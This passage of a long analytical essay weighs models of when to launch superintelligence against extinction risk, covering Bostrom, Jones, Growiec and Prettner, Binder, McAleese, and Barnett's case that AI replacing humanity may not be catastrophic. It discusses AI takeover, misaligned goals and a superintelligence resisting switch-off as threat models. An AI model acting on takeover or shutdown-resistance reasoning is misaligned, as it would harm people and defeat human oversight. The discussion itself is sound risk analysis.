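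He also considers a case in which the hazard falls to 1/1,400 as soon as the pause begins. With a starting risk of 50 per cent on the schedule above, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to about 15 years for someone who discounts at 1.5 per cent. The best pause is still finite because people still want the better life that a launch might bring.

Bostrom thinks a sudden change for the worse is more likely, since AI systems just short of AGI could spread biological weapons or help start a war, while new medicines take years to reach people. If the hazard doubled, the best pause for an 80 per cent risk would fall from 6.3 to 2.6 years. This is a good argument against waiting in a world that is becoming more dangerous, but the systems just short of AGI might have caused that danger, and a broader halt would hold them back too.

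### How many people die during the wait

All these results depend on how many people die while the world waits, and the model's death rate is a serious weakness. In the model, everyone has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, because a constant hazard of 1/40 produces an average of 40 more years of life. But Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year in a population of 8.2 billion, or 0.76 per cent.

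The two figures are consistent. Most people alive today are young or middle-aged, and most of their deaths are decades away. The constant hazard gives the right average remaining lifespan but places many of those deaths too early, in the years when a delay would happen. In the model, 22 per cent of people die in the first ten years, compared with about 7 per cent at the present death rate.

Bostrom did not run his model with the present death rate, but this is easy to do with his formula. With *m*₀ at 0.0076 and safety progress at 10 per cent a year, the threshold falls from 19 to about 6 per cent, and the wait from a starting risk of 50 per cent grows from 9 to 20 years.

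That overcorrects, because today's population will age and its death rate will rise. A rate fixed at 0.76 per cent would give people another 130 years on average. If the rate instead starts at 0.76 per cent and rises by 3.7 per cent a year, people have the same 40 years left on average that Bostrom assumes, and about 9 per cent of them die in the first ten years. Under this assumption, the threshold rises over time, and the best time to launch is when the falling risk meets it. The table compares the three assumptions at 10 per cent safety progress, and only the top row is Bostrom's.

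| Yearly death rate before a launch | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, constant | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 19% |
| 0.76%, rising as people age | 8 years | 15 years | 18 years | 8–12% |
| 0.76%, constant | 11 years | 20 years | 24 years | 6% |

The middle row is the most realistic for people now alive, though the steady rise is a simplification. It keeps all of Bostrom's moral assumptions, including that only existing people count, but the waits are much longer, most of all for moderate risks. Someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent should wait eight years rather than eight months.

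Bostrom reasonably asked readers not to dwell on the exact numbers from his simple model, but using a realistic death rate also changes the pattern. He concludes that the best delay is usually under ten years unless the risk is very high and progress is slow. With the realistic rate, this is no longer true at 10 per cent progress a year. It remains true when research is fast. At 50 per cent progress a year, the best delay for an initial risk of 50 per cent grows only from 3.9 to about 5.4 years.

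The threshold in the bottom row could be too low, because the present death rate leaves out disasters that haven't happened, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If these added a 0.2 per cent chance each year that everyone dies, and a successful launch removed it, the threshold would rise from about 6 to 8 per cent. The added risk would have to be far larger to bring the threshold back to 19 per cent.

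#### Doing the calculation again later

The bottom row also helps show why people using a model that counts only the living wouldn't postpone launch forever. If they run it again each year, the risk is lower each time and the remaining wait is shorter. One reader had worried that they would get the same delay every time and never launch.

But the reader was partly right. If people repeat the calculation in fifteen years, they will also count the children born since. Those children will keep the overall death rate well below the rate among the surviving members of today's population, so the threshold will be lower and the launch will be postponed further. If births held the rate at 0.76 per cent, the launch would come after 20 years instead of 15. Bostrom raises a related worry in a footnote, that each new group of decision-makers might have its own reasons for delay. In this model the postponement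 does end, because safety research keeps reducing the risk.

### The price of a year's delay

The same arithmetic gives a rough break-even point for delay that doesn't depend on any forecast of safety progress. During a year's delay, about 0.76 per cent of the people now alive would die, some of whom superintelligence might have saved. For people now alive, the delay therefore breaks even if it lowers the chance that the launch kills everyone by about 0.76 percentage points.

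Each percentage point of risk that all 8.2 billion people die amounts to 82 million expected deaths, about as many as now occur worldwide in sixteen months.

This slightly overstates the price of waiting, because the people who die during the delay would not all have been saved. If a launch would kill everyone with probability *p*, they had only a 1 − *p* chance of a long life. The survivors also enjoy an extra ordinary year, worth about 0.07 points when the prize is 1,400 years. The break-even reduction is therefore

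0.76 × (1 − *p*) − 0.07 percentage points

or about 0.5 points at a 20 per cent risk and 0.3 points at a 50 per cent risk. It would be lower still if some of those who die could not have been saved even by an aligned superintelligence. On the other hand, it will rise as today's population ages. In fifteen years the death rate in the middle row of the table is about 1.3 per cent.

People can use this rate without settling on a precise probability of catastrophe. Suppose someone thinks that a well-run year of research would cut the risk by a tenth. If the risk is 20 per cent, the year lowers it by 2 points, about four times the reduction needed to justify the delay. If the risk is 2 per cent, the year lowers it by only 0.2 points, and waiting loses more lives than it saves. The lives lost and saved balance at a risk of about 6 per cent.

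Much of the disagreement between people who care equally about saving lives comes from how much risk reduction they think would justify a year's delay. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100. If a launch carried that risk, removing it completely would justify a delay of only about six months. Yudkowsky and Soares think a launch would almost certainly kill everyone, so the people who die during a delay would have had almost no chance of being saved. On their view, a year's delay needs to reduce the risk only very slightly, and even very slow progress on safety would justify waiting.

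The price is also higher for old people than for young ones, because more of them die in any given year.

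## How economists weigh extinction risk against growth and longer lives

Bostrom counts the years of life people would lose by waiting. Economists usually start with wealth, because an AI that can do research could also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Charles Jones of Stanford asks how much extinction risk that wealth would justify. He concludes that wealth justifies surprisingly little risk unless people also live longer.

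### Running a dangerous AI for a limited time

Jones imagines a planner who wants the best for everyone and must decide how long to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption per person by a rate *g*, say 10 per cent, and carries a constant chance δ of killing everyone. After *T* years the planner switches the AI off, and any survivors keep their higher consumption for good. The planner chooses *T* to maximise

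*e*^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*₀*e*^(*gT*))

The first part is the chance that humanity survives. The second is the wellbeing people get from their new level of consumption, where *c*₀ is the level today. Jones counts death as zero and uses a standard formula for wellbeing:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), or *ū* + log *c* if γ is 1

Here γ, which economists call risk aversion, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. (Bostrom's γ does the same for extra years of life.) The constant *ū* makes being alive better than being dead.

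The planner should keep the AI running until a year of life is worth *g*/δ times a year's consumption, where *g* is the growth rate the AI brings and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. Jones puts the ratio at about 6 for Americans today, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000 a year. If the AI brings 10 per cent growth at a 1 per cent yearly risk, *g*/δ is 10, so the AI should run until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption.

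| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, *g*/δ falls to 5, which is below 6, so the planner should never switch the AI on, whatever the value of γ.

The results differ so much because wellbeing has a ceiling when γ is above 1. If γ is 2 and today's consumption counts as 1, wellbeing is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption. It is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles and 6.9 if it rises tenfold, but it can't exceed 7 however much consumption grows. Faster growth moves people toward that ceiling sooner but doesn't raise it. A person who already has a home gains little from a second and even less from a third. A person who dies loses all 6 units, including the enjoyment of everything they had before the AI arrived.

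### When the AI also lengthens lives

Jones's second model more closely resembles launching a superintelligence. The planner either uses the AI or never does, and all the extinction risk comes at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and each person has a 1 per cent chance of dying each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking if the AI only makes people richer, and if it also halves the death rate.

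| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 2, going from 10 per cent growth to infinite wealth raises the tolerable risk by only about two percentage points, while adding a halved death rate to 10 per cent growth raises it by 24. If the AI halved the death rate but brought no extra growth, the tolerable risk under Jones's formula would still be about 26 per cent. Adding 10 per cent growth raises it by only another three points.

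Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units". A planner who risks people's lives for wealth is risking everything they enjoy for small additions to it, whereas each extra year of life brings as much wellbeing as an ordinary one, apart from discounting. So in Jones's model, if γ is 2 or more, wealth alone justifies a risk of at most about 7 per cent, and only life extension could justify a risk of 25 per cent.

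This contrast arises partly because Jones assumes that later years of life are worth as much as earlier ones. Someone who would refuse Bostrom's coin flip between death and a doubled lifespan values the extra years less, and should accept less risk than the table shows.

Halving the death rate is also a larger change in the model than in real life. People in the model don't age, so halving their death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Real people's risk of death doubles about every eight years, so halving it would add only about eight years of life. Someone with 40 years left who discounts the future at 1 per cent a year should accept a risk of about 14 per cent to gain those eight years. If medicine cut the death rate to Bostrom's 0.07 per cent, the highest acceptable risk under Jones's formula would be about 48 per cent, with γ at 2 and no extra growth. Abolishing death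 would raise that only to 51 per cent, because Jones's planner also discounts the distant future.

Jones counts people born later, but a planner who counted only people now alive and discounted at 1 per cent would get the same results, because the formula uses only the gap between the discount rate and the birth rate.

### A tolerance close to zero

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper that first circulated in 2025, reach a far more cautious conclusion. They separate the ways an AI that can do all valuable work might lead to disaster. Let *p*₁ be the chance that people build it, *p*₂ the chance that it then takes over, and *p*₃ the chance that it is misaligned when it does. Even an aligned system might be unable to correct its goals when circumstances change, which has probability *p*₄. The chance of doom is

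*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

If all four are 50 per cent, the result is 19 per cent, and a third of that comes from systems that were aligned at first.

The scenarios show how such a system could fail:

- It doesn't care about people at all.
- It provides most of what people want but leaves out something they need to live, such as fresh water.
- It counts something lethal, such as a new drug, as good for people.
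- It pursues growth without noticing that the side effects are becoming deadly.
- It stops working after people have forgotten how to live without it.

Growiec and Prettner expect slow human decisions to hold the economy back unless AI takes over. They therefore conclude that only an AI that takes over, stays aligned and can correct itself would bring both safety and explosive growth. They then ask how much risk of immediate extinction a planner should accept for growth of 30 per cent a year, using a 3 per cent discount rate.

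| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 (their preferred value) | 0.28% |
| 2 | About 0.001% |

With risk aversion at 1.5, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the danger kept rising with consumption, the planner would never accept it.

Growiec and Prettner's results point in the same direction as Jones's, but the size of the difference depends on an odd choice of scale. They measure consumption against the minimum a person needs to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. For an average American, the minimum would be roughly a dollar a year. On this scale, with risk aversion at 1.5, people already have 99.5 per cent of the greatest possible wellbeing, so no amount of growth could justify even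 a half per cent risk.

Jones notes that Americans live about 50 times as well as people in the poorest countries. If people today consumed 50 times the minimum instead of 47,000 times, the same calculation would give a tolerable risk of about 9 per cent. Risk aversion well above 1 makes wealth a poor reason to gamble with extinction, but a tolerable risk as low as 0.28 per cent also requires assuming that people are already almost as well off as they can be.

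Growiec and Prettner also leave longer lives out of their calculations. They acknowledge that the gamble would be more attractive if AI reduced deaths from other causes, as in Jones's second model. Their figures therefore count against hurrying for the sake of growth, but not against Bostrom's argument from longer lives.

### Paying to reduce the risk

So far the planner can only accept or refuse the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI is coming and asks what people should pay to make it safer. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. During the Covid pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

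In Jones's main example, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He calculates that people should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 per cent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averages 8.1 per cent of GDP. In a third of the simulations the best level is zero, mostly because the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it.

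The main example is hard to reconcile with the $10 million value of life it assumes. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person at today's GDP, while lowering the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000. Jones seems to have counted the ten years of spending as if it reduced consumption for only one year. If all ten years are counted, spending is worthwhile in his example only when the initial risk is above about 2.4 per cent, and the best level reaches 15.8 per cent of GDP when the risk is 10 per cent.

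The latest median risk estimate in the AI Impacts survey is also 10 per cent, so someone who takes that figure at face value can still accept his conclusion. The general case for spending more doesn't depend on his model. Shulman and Thornley also argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, even without giving special weight to future generations.

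### Growing out of danger

Jones and his critics mostly assume that a world without advanced AI is safe from extinction. Leopold Aschenbrenner challenged that assumption in an early draft on existential risk and growth. He suggested that we may be living in a "time of perils", when our technology is advanced enough to destroy us but we are not yet rich enough to be willing to spend much on safety. Faster growth would raise the risk at first but bring us through the dangerous period sooner.

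Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological growth can reduce the total risk of catastrophe. A civilisation that stays at a level of technology with any constant risk of catastrophe will eventually suffer one. Suppose the dangerous period lasts 100 years at a risk of 0.2 per cent a year, for a total risk of about 18 per cent. If technology advanced twice as fast and the yearly risk at each stage stayed the same, the period would last 50 years and the total risk would fall to about 10 per cent. Growth also makes people more willing to pay for safety because, like Jones's rich planner, they have less use for extra consumption and more to lose by dying.

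This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it gives little support to launching superintelligence early. It applies best to dangers that last as long as people remain at a certain stage of technology, such as the danger of nuclear war, whereas the danger from a launch comes from taking a new step. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that if each new technology is a separate gamble, taking the gambles sooner doesn't make them safer.

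Faster growth can also raise the risk of extinction if safety doesn't keep up. In one example, technology makes the world more dangerous while protective measures improve at a fixed pace. Humanity has a chance of surviving if technology advances slowly, but none if it advances quickly. People who want to delay superintelligence similarly fear that AI will improve faster than alignment research.

Wealth may not make countries more cautious either. A commenter in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argues that countries build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model omits this fear because its planner can simply choose safety. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) still conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. But that rate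 applies to technology in general, and a government could slow the most dangerous AI work while encouraging vaccines and other protective technology.

### Planners, probabilities and the price of a life

Models with a single planner also leave out disagreements between people. In Jones's first model, with γ at 2 and a yearly risk of 2 per cent, the average American should never want to switch the AI on. Someone with half the average consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own consumption, and should want to run the AI for more than five years, at a total risk of about 10 per cent. A planner who decides using average consumption would overrule one of them. Growiec and Prettner add that a few politicians and company heads will probably make the decision, and that these people may be unusually willing to take risks.

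The planner in the model also knows the exact risk, which nobody does in reality. With γ at 1, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1 per cent and not at all if it is 2 per cent. A planner who thought the two equally likely should run it for about seven and a half years. Jones invented both risk figures as illustrations, and real estimates of the risk differ by far more than a factor of two.

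Assuming a constant yearly risk makes sense if people can switch the machine off after four and a half years and keep what it has given them, but a misaligned superintelligence might not allow that. Jones's second model avoids this problem by putting all the risk at launch, but it leaves out the option of waiting for a safer system. He acknowledges that it may be best to delay until research can't lower the risk any further, and only then apply his limits. A tolerable risk of 29 per cent, like Bostrom's 97 per cent, is therefore not a reason to launch today.

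Economists estimate the value of a life from choices about much smaller risks. If 10,000 workers each accept $1,000 for an extra one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they receive $10 million for one expected death. This is poor evidence of what any of them would want in return for accepting a 29 per cent chance of death. That is a serious problem for the argument from growth. In Jones's second model with γ at 2 and 10 per cent growth, halving the value of a year of life raises the tolerable risk from 4.9 to 8.7 per cent, and doubling the value lowers it to 2.6 per cent. But if the AI's only benefit is to halve the death rate, the tolerable risk stays close to 26 per cent in all three cases, because the gain and the possible loss are both in years of life and their value in money hardly matters.

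Jones's planner also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, and Jones accepts that their view could justify lower limits on acceptable risk. Growiec and Prettner say this view may have an evolutionary basis, since a population can replace some of its members through births but can't recover if everyone dies at once.

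## Whether future generations count

People who think it worse for everyone to die at once than for the same number to die over many years usually have future generations in mind. Suppose every human being became infertile tonight, but machines looked after the old, everyone now alive had a long and good life, and the last person died peacefully in about 2140. Humanity would end, but nobody would have died early or suffered.

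On a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist or will exist anyway, very little goes wrong if no more children are born. Some of the living will grieve for the children they wanted, and their grief counts, but the children themselves lose nothing because they never exist. The impersonal view also counts possible future people, so losing the thousands of generations that might have followed would be one of the worst things that could happen.

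Both views lead to conclusions that many people reject. Someone who counts only existing people must prefer this childless world to an ordinary one if the living are slightly happier in it. Someone who simply adds up possible lives must accept that 8 billion living people hardly matter beside the trillions who might come after them. One defender of Bostrom's 2026 paper calls that second conclusion a ghastly moral stance and would reject it even if they thought the risk from AI was higher.

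### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" starts from what is lost by delaying space settlement. Stars are giving off unused energy that a civilisation spread among them could use to support people. He calculated that each second of delay in settling our supercluster, the vast collection of galaxies around the Milky Way, loses more than 100 trillion potential lives, even counting only biological humans.

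In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though the scale of what delay wastes seems an overwhelming argument for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of what they offer, while extinction wastes all of it. If the future would last a billion years, lowering the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, a hundredth of that time. Bostrom's own figure was over 10 million years. He also noted in the paper that a concern mainly for people now alive favours speed.

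*Astronomical waste*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that his phrase originally referred to the value lost through delay, but that later writers usually use it for the value lost through extinction. It suggests "astronomical stakes" for the later meaning.

A delay helps only while it makes the launch safer, and it can expose humanity to other dangers, so the figure doesn't mean that humanity should wait 10 million years.

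### Danger during the wait and danger at launch

Bostrom uses "state risks" for dangers that build up with time, such as asteroid strikes and nuclear war, and "step risks" for dangers that come mostly at one moment, such as the launch of a superintelligence. Delaying the launch may lower the step risk, but it leaves humanity exposed for longer to state risks that an aligned superintelligence could protect people from.

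Damon Binder worked out in 2021 how to balance the two. Let *s*(*t*) be the chance that a launch after *t* years succeeds, and *h* the chance per year that something else destroys humanity first. The chance that humanity comes through both dangers is

*e*^(−*ht*) × *s*(*t*)

This rises with *t* as long as *s* grows each year by a proportion larger than *h*. Suppose one more year of research would raise the chance of success from 80 to 82 per cent, a proportional gain of 2.5 per cent. If the yearly risk from everything else is 0.1 per cent, people should wait to launch until the proportional gain has fallen to 0.1 per cent.

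If the risk of a launch falls by 10 per cent a year, as in many of Bostrom's examples, that point comes when the risk is just under 1 per cent. The threshold is *h*/(*h* + *r*), where *h* is the yearly chance of humanity's extinction and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. Bostrom's formula is nearly the same, but it uses the yearly chance of a person's death instead of *h*. The next table gives the results of both formulas for a starting risk of 50 per cent.

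| What people lose by waiting | Chance per year | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own lives, in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 19% | 9 years |
| Their own lives, at the present death rate | 0.76% | 6% | 20 years |
| Humanity's future, with Binder's figure | 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years |
| Humanity's future, if natural hazards are the only other danger | 0.0001% | 0.001% | About 100 years |

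Nearly half of the people now alive would die during the 38-year wait, allowing for an ageing population. On the impersonal view, the wait is worth these deaths because others would be born and humanity's future would be much safer.

In Binder's model, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument against stagnation, a constant yearly risk makes even a dangerous launch better than waiting forever. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to take risks of a few per cent. But his model assumes that every success is equally good and leaves out fates worse than extinction.

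A government that cares mainly about its own survival would launch sooner. If it thought it had a 1 per cent chance each year of being destroyed in a war, it would launch once the risk from AGI fell below about 9 per cent. Binder concludes that progress on safety could lead such a government to launch too early for humanity as a whole. If researchers published a technique that lowered the risk from 12 to 5 per cent, the government would launch, although 5 per cent is still far too high for humanity. Without the technique it would have held back, perhaps long enough for the risk to fall further.

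#### Whether the other dangers are large enough to matter

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses rough numbers to compare natural existential risks with the risk from AI. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, because researchers had done some work on alignment but not much. He also guesses that each year of research lowers this risk by about one percentage point, which would solve the problem in fifty years. Natural risks total about 1 in 10,000 per century, so delaying superintelligence by a year adds about 0.0001 percentage points of natural risk and removes about one percentage point of AI risk.

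Including human-made dangers makes the comparison closer. In Ord's estimates, the risks other than AI total about 7 per cent over a century, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Fifty years of waiting would then carry a risk of about 3.4 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for an immediate launch. Even if McAleese's guess about research were ten times too high, a year's delay would at first remove slightly more risk than it added. But if the risk from AI is already low, or research hardly reduces it, the same reasoning favours speed. McAleese therefore concludes that delay can raise or lower total existential risk, depending mostly on how large the AI risk is compared with the other risks.

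The order in which technologies arrive also matters. If molecular nanotechnology or much more powerful synthetic biology comes first, people will have to survive it without a superintelligence to help them. Computer hardware may also keep improving during a delay, so that the first superintelligence becomes powerful very suddenly. But a delay would also give people time to make themselves more intelligent, which might help them solve alignment. McAleese recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, which avoids the need for a single best date for everything.

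### If AI replaced humanity

The argument from "Astronomical Waste" assumes that human extinction would leave the future empty. Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI who opposes a pause, thinks this would be true if an asteroid killed everyone but not if AI systems did, because those systems could go on to settle the galaxies. If those systems were conscious, or had preferences that matter morally, their lives could be as valuable as human ones.

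Utilitarians hold that people should bring about as much wellbeing as possible, no matter whose it is. Barnett argues that they therefore have no reason to prefer a galaxy full of happy humans to one full of equally happy machines. On this account, anyone who calls the second outcome an existential catastrophe values the human species for its own sake, which utilitarianism does not. Barnett compares an AI takeover to the way each human generation dies and is replaced by the next.

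He thinks that AI killing everyone would be a disaster for the people who died. But if their deaths are the main loss, he says, one has to weigh them against the deaths that a delay would cause among the same people, which makes the case for a long delay much weaker. He accepts that delay makes sense for someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, and favours speed if the risk is below about 15 per cent. In his earlier essay *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he considers three moral outlooks: a utilitarian one, one that values the human species as such, and one that puts people now alive first. He finds that a significant delay for the sake of alignment is clearly beneficial only on the second.

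#### Replies to Barnett

AI systems may well not be conscious, and if they weren't, a galaxy full of them would have no more moral value than one full of rocks. Barnett answers that many people who worry about AI also expect it to be conscious, because they think consciousness depends on what a system computes, not what it is made of. Economic pressure will also push developers towards systems that act on their own goals, and he thinks the preferences of such systems could matter morally.

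This shows that an AI civilisation might have some value, but the astronomical argument for caution fails only if the AIs' future would be almost exactly as good as ours, or better. If their future would on average be worth a fraction *v* of a human one, human extinction would lose 1 − *v* of the future's value. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is then still worth 5 million years of delay if *v* is a half, and 100,000 years if *v* is 99 per cent.

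Barnett says there is too little evidence about what AI systems will want to assume that they would make the future either worse or better. His critics answer that people's own experience and values are evidence about what makes life worth living. Children share most of their parents' genes and culture, but an AI may share much less, so the critics argue that a future it designed is more likely to leave out what people care about. Barnett replies that AI systems learn from human writing and human training, so their goals won't be random.

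Both points have some merit, but Barnett's comparison with the next generation is too generous to AI, because a misaligned system that killed everybody would probably not have values much like ours. A critic replying to *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* thinks the essay mostly misses the point, and that keeping resources from unaligned AIs makes sense even for a utilitarian. An aligned superintelligence could also help create many happy machines if people decided this was good, so nobody has to choose between a future with machines and one with humans.

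If nobody knows how much an AI civilisation would be worth, that is a reason to wait and find out. A few decades is a short time compared with billions of years, and mistakenly handing the future to unconscious machines would be permanent. Barnett asks why the default should be delay rather than acceleration. Delay keeps the option of launching later, whereas a launch can't be undone. This argument weakens only if waiting is itself dangerous or if nobody uses the time to learn anything.

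Others accept Barnett's charge, which is only that the usual case for delay isn't purely utilitarian. They can agree with him and still want the delay, because they aren't strict utilitarians and they want humanity to continue. Some add that each generation inherits a civilisation from its ancestors and owes it to its descendants, and so has no right to give it away.

### Counting only the living

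Bostrom's 2026 paper takes a person-affecting view that leaves out future generations, and many readers objected. One compared its outlook to that of a sociopath willing to kill anyone who stood between him and immortality. The comparison is unfair because the view counts all 8 billion living people equally, and someone who holds it could devote their life to helping others.

A better objection is that living people care about what happens after they die. They want their children and grandchildren to be happy, and many want humanity to carry on. Bostrom's QALY calculations leave out whether the world ends after they die. Someone with a person-affecting view could still aim to give people what they want, including the survival of humanity. Bostrom agrees that people have such wishes, and adds that concern for one's children favours a later launch but concern for one's parents an earlier one.

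Another critic applies the paper's reasoning to earlier generations. Suppose that people in the year 1500 have 30 years left on average, and an alchemist offers them an elixir with a 5 per cent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone. Drinking it gives an average of 70 years, so by this reasoning they should all drink, and almost certainly nobody alive today would have been born. Bostrom's timing model doesn't avoid this result, because it implies that they should drink at once if nobody is improving the elixir.

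A strict believer in the person-affecting view can answer that people who never existed would have had no complaint. This is consistent, but few people alive today will feel that their ancestors would have been right to drink. The critic also worries about a habit of taking such gambles. If people accepted a 1 per cent risk of extinction every year for faster progress, humanity would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. A good reply is that launching a superintelligence might be the only gamble of this kind people ever face, so accepting it once wouldn't commit them to accepting it every year.

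The same critic overstates the case in saying that the choice of moral view settles the answer before any calculation begins. If safety improves by 10 per cent a year, both views recommend waiting when the risk is 50 per cent and launching when it is half a per cent. They disagree when the risk is between about 1 per cent and an upper limit of 6 or 19 per cent, depending on the death rate. But many people's estimates fall in that range, so the moral question may well decide the answer for them.

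Bostrom replied in the online discussion that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one party in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to how plausible it seems. If one instead multiplied each theory's plausibility by the stakes under that theory, even a small chance that the impersonal view is right would outweigh everything else, because possible future people are so numerous. In a parliament, the party representing people now alive could still bargain for something, such as generous funding for longevity research during a long pause.

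Bostrom also points out that his earlier papers isolated the impersonal view in the same way, and that philosophers routinely do this. His critics answer that he doesn't always state that his argument assumes a person-affecting stance. His abstract opens with the surgery comparison, stated without qualification, and mentions that stance only in the next sentence. The title does refer to "existing people", but existing people may care about posterity, so readers can't tell from the title that the paper leaves such concerns out.

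### How much people care about posterity

Bostrom and his critics also disagree about how much ordinary people care about future generations. He notes that governments borrow from future generations and spend far more on the comfort of present citizens than on nuclear waste or climate change. One of his defenders adds that birth rates are falling worldwide. The critics reply that governments do plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead, and that they neglect most distant problems because nobody can predict them. Extinction is an exception because its permanence is easy to predict.

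People's behaviour is poor evidence of how much they care about future generations. A couple who have one child may care a great deal about humanity's future but see no way to affect it. Experiments can test the question more directly. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was much greater than the difference between the first and second, but predicted that most people would think the opposite.

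Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested his prediction with a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent rather than 99. In other versions, the victims were zebras, people became infertile instead of dying, a short text reminded participants of the long-term consequences, or survival led to a very long and wonderful future. The table gives the share of participants who thought the final step, to extinction, was the worse one. It leaves out the minority who didn't rank the three outcomes in the expected order.

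| Version | British participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become infertile | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| People die, and survival would lead to utopia | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right about the plain question. But in the infertility version, which is close to the childless world, nearly half of the British participants thought losing humanity was worse than losing four-fifths of its fertility. Among Americans, the result for this version was not clearly different from the result for the plain one. The last row is the most relevant to AI, because people who want to hurry usually promise a future much like the utopia in the experiment. Most participants who imagined such a future thought losing it was the worst part of extinction.

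Even the first row is compatible with a strong concern for future generations. If 80 per cent of people died, 6.6 billion of today's 8.2 billion lives would be lost. Extinction would add the other 1.6 billion and the whole future to that loss. Someone who values the future as much as 4 billion living people would therefore still consider the initial loss worse than the additional one. Yet with those 4 billion included in the loss from extinction, a year's delay would need to cut the risk by only about 0.5 percentage points to be justified, rather than about 0.76.

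In a blog post also called *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert (2019) concludes that people's views on this subject may be relatively unstable, since a reminder alone changes them. He and his colleagues also asked Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, which is close to asking whether the impersonal view is true. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint.

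More recent surveys show the same instability. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of participants in the United States and China thought it would be bad if humans went extinct in the next hundred years, and fewer than one in ten thought it would be good. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations. In one American survey, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments. When another group of Americans ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

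Participants gave extinction a low ranking even though they didn't think it was very unlikely. The median American put the chance this century at 5 per cent but said it would have to be 30 per cent to become the top priority. The median Chinese participant gave 15 and 40 per cent. Coleman and colleagues then asked some Americans to think first about a threat to a city of a million people. This lowered the level of risk they required from 20 to 9.5 per cent but had no clear effect on how they ranked extinction against other issues. The participants' answers don't consistently support either Bostrom or his critics.

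Concern for future generations can change the launch date even if people aren't consistent longtermists. One reader of Bostrom's paper proposed modifying his model so that people make a modest sacrifice for all future generations, giving up a tenth of their own life expectancy. With this change, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and safety improves by 10 per cent a year, Bostrom's formula delays the launch from nine years to nearly twenty, and the risk at launch falls from 19 to about 6 per cent.

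## Who may take the risk for everyone

Using a model to calculate the best date to launch superintelligence does not show that anyone has the right to launch it then. Bostrom's comparison to surgery is weakest on this point, because a heart patient who agrees to an operation risks his own life, while a company that launched superintelligence would risk the lives of 8.2 billion people, very few of whom had agreed to it.

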